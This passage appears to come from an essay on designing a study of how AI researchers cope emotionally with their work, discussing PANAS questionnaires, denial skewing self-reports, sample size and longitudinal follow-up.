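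PANAS would help distinguish people who are at ease from people who feel very little. Someone who is coping well should score low on the negative emotions and reasonably high on the positive ones, while someone who is numb might score low on both. But people can answer inaccurately without meaning to. *Effect of denial on cardiac health and psychological assessment*, a study of 204 men with heart disease, found that denial obscured the connection between how ill the men were and how tense, depressed or tired they said they felt. The participant in the online discussion suggested that anyone who distrusts questionnaires could use smartwatches to record heart rate, though physical activity also raises it.

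If the link between avoidance and later distress is as weak among AI researchers as it was among the bereaved adults, the study would need about 400 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Psychologists would also have to ask everyone the same questions several times, because they couldn't tell from a single survey whether low estimates make researchers calm or being calm leads them to give low estimates. And they would have to keep in touch with people who leave the field, because emotional distance may have worked least well for some of them.
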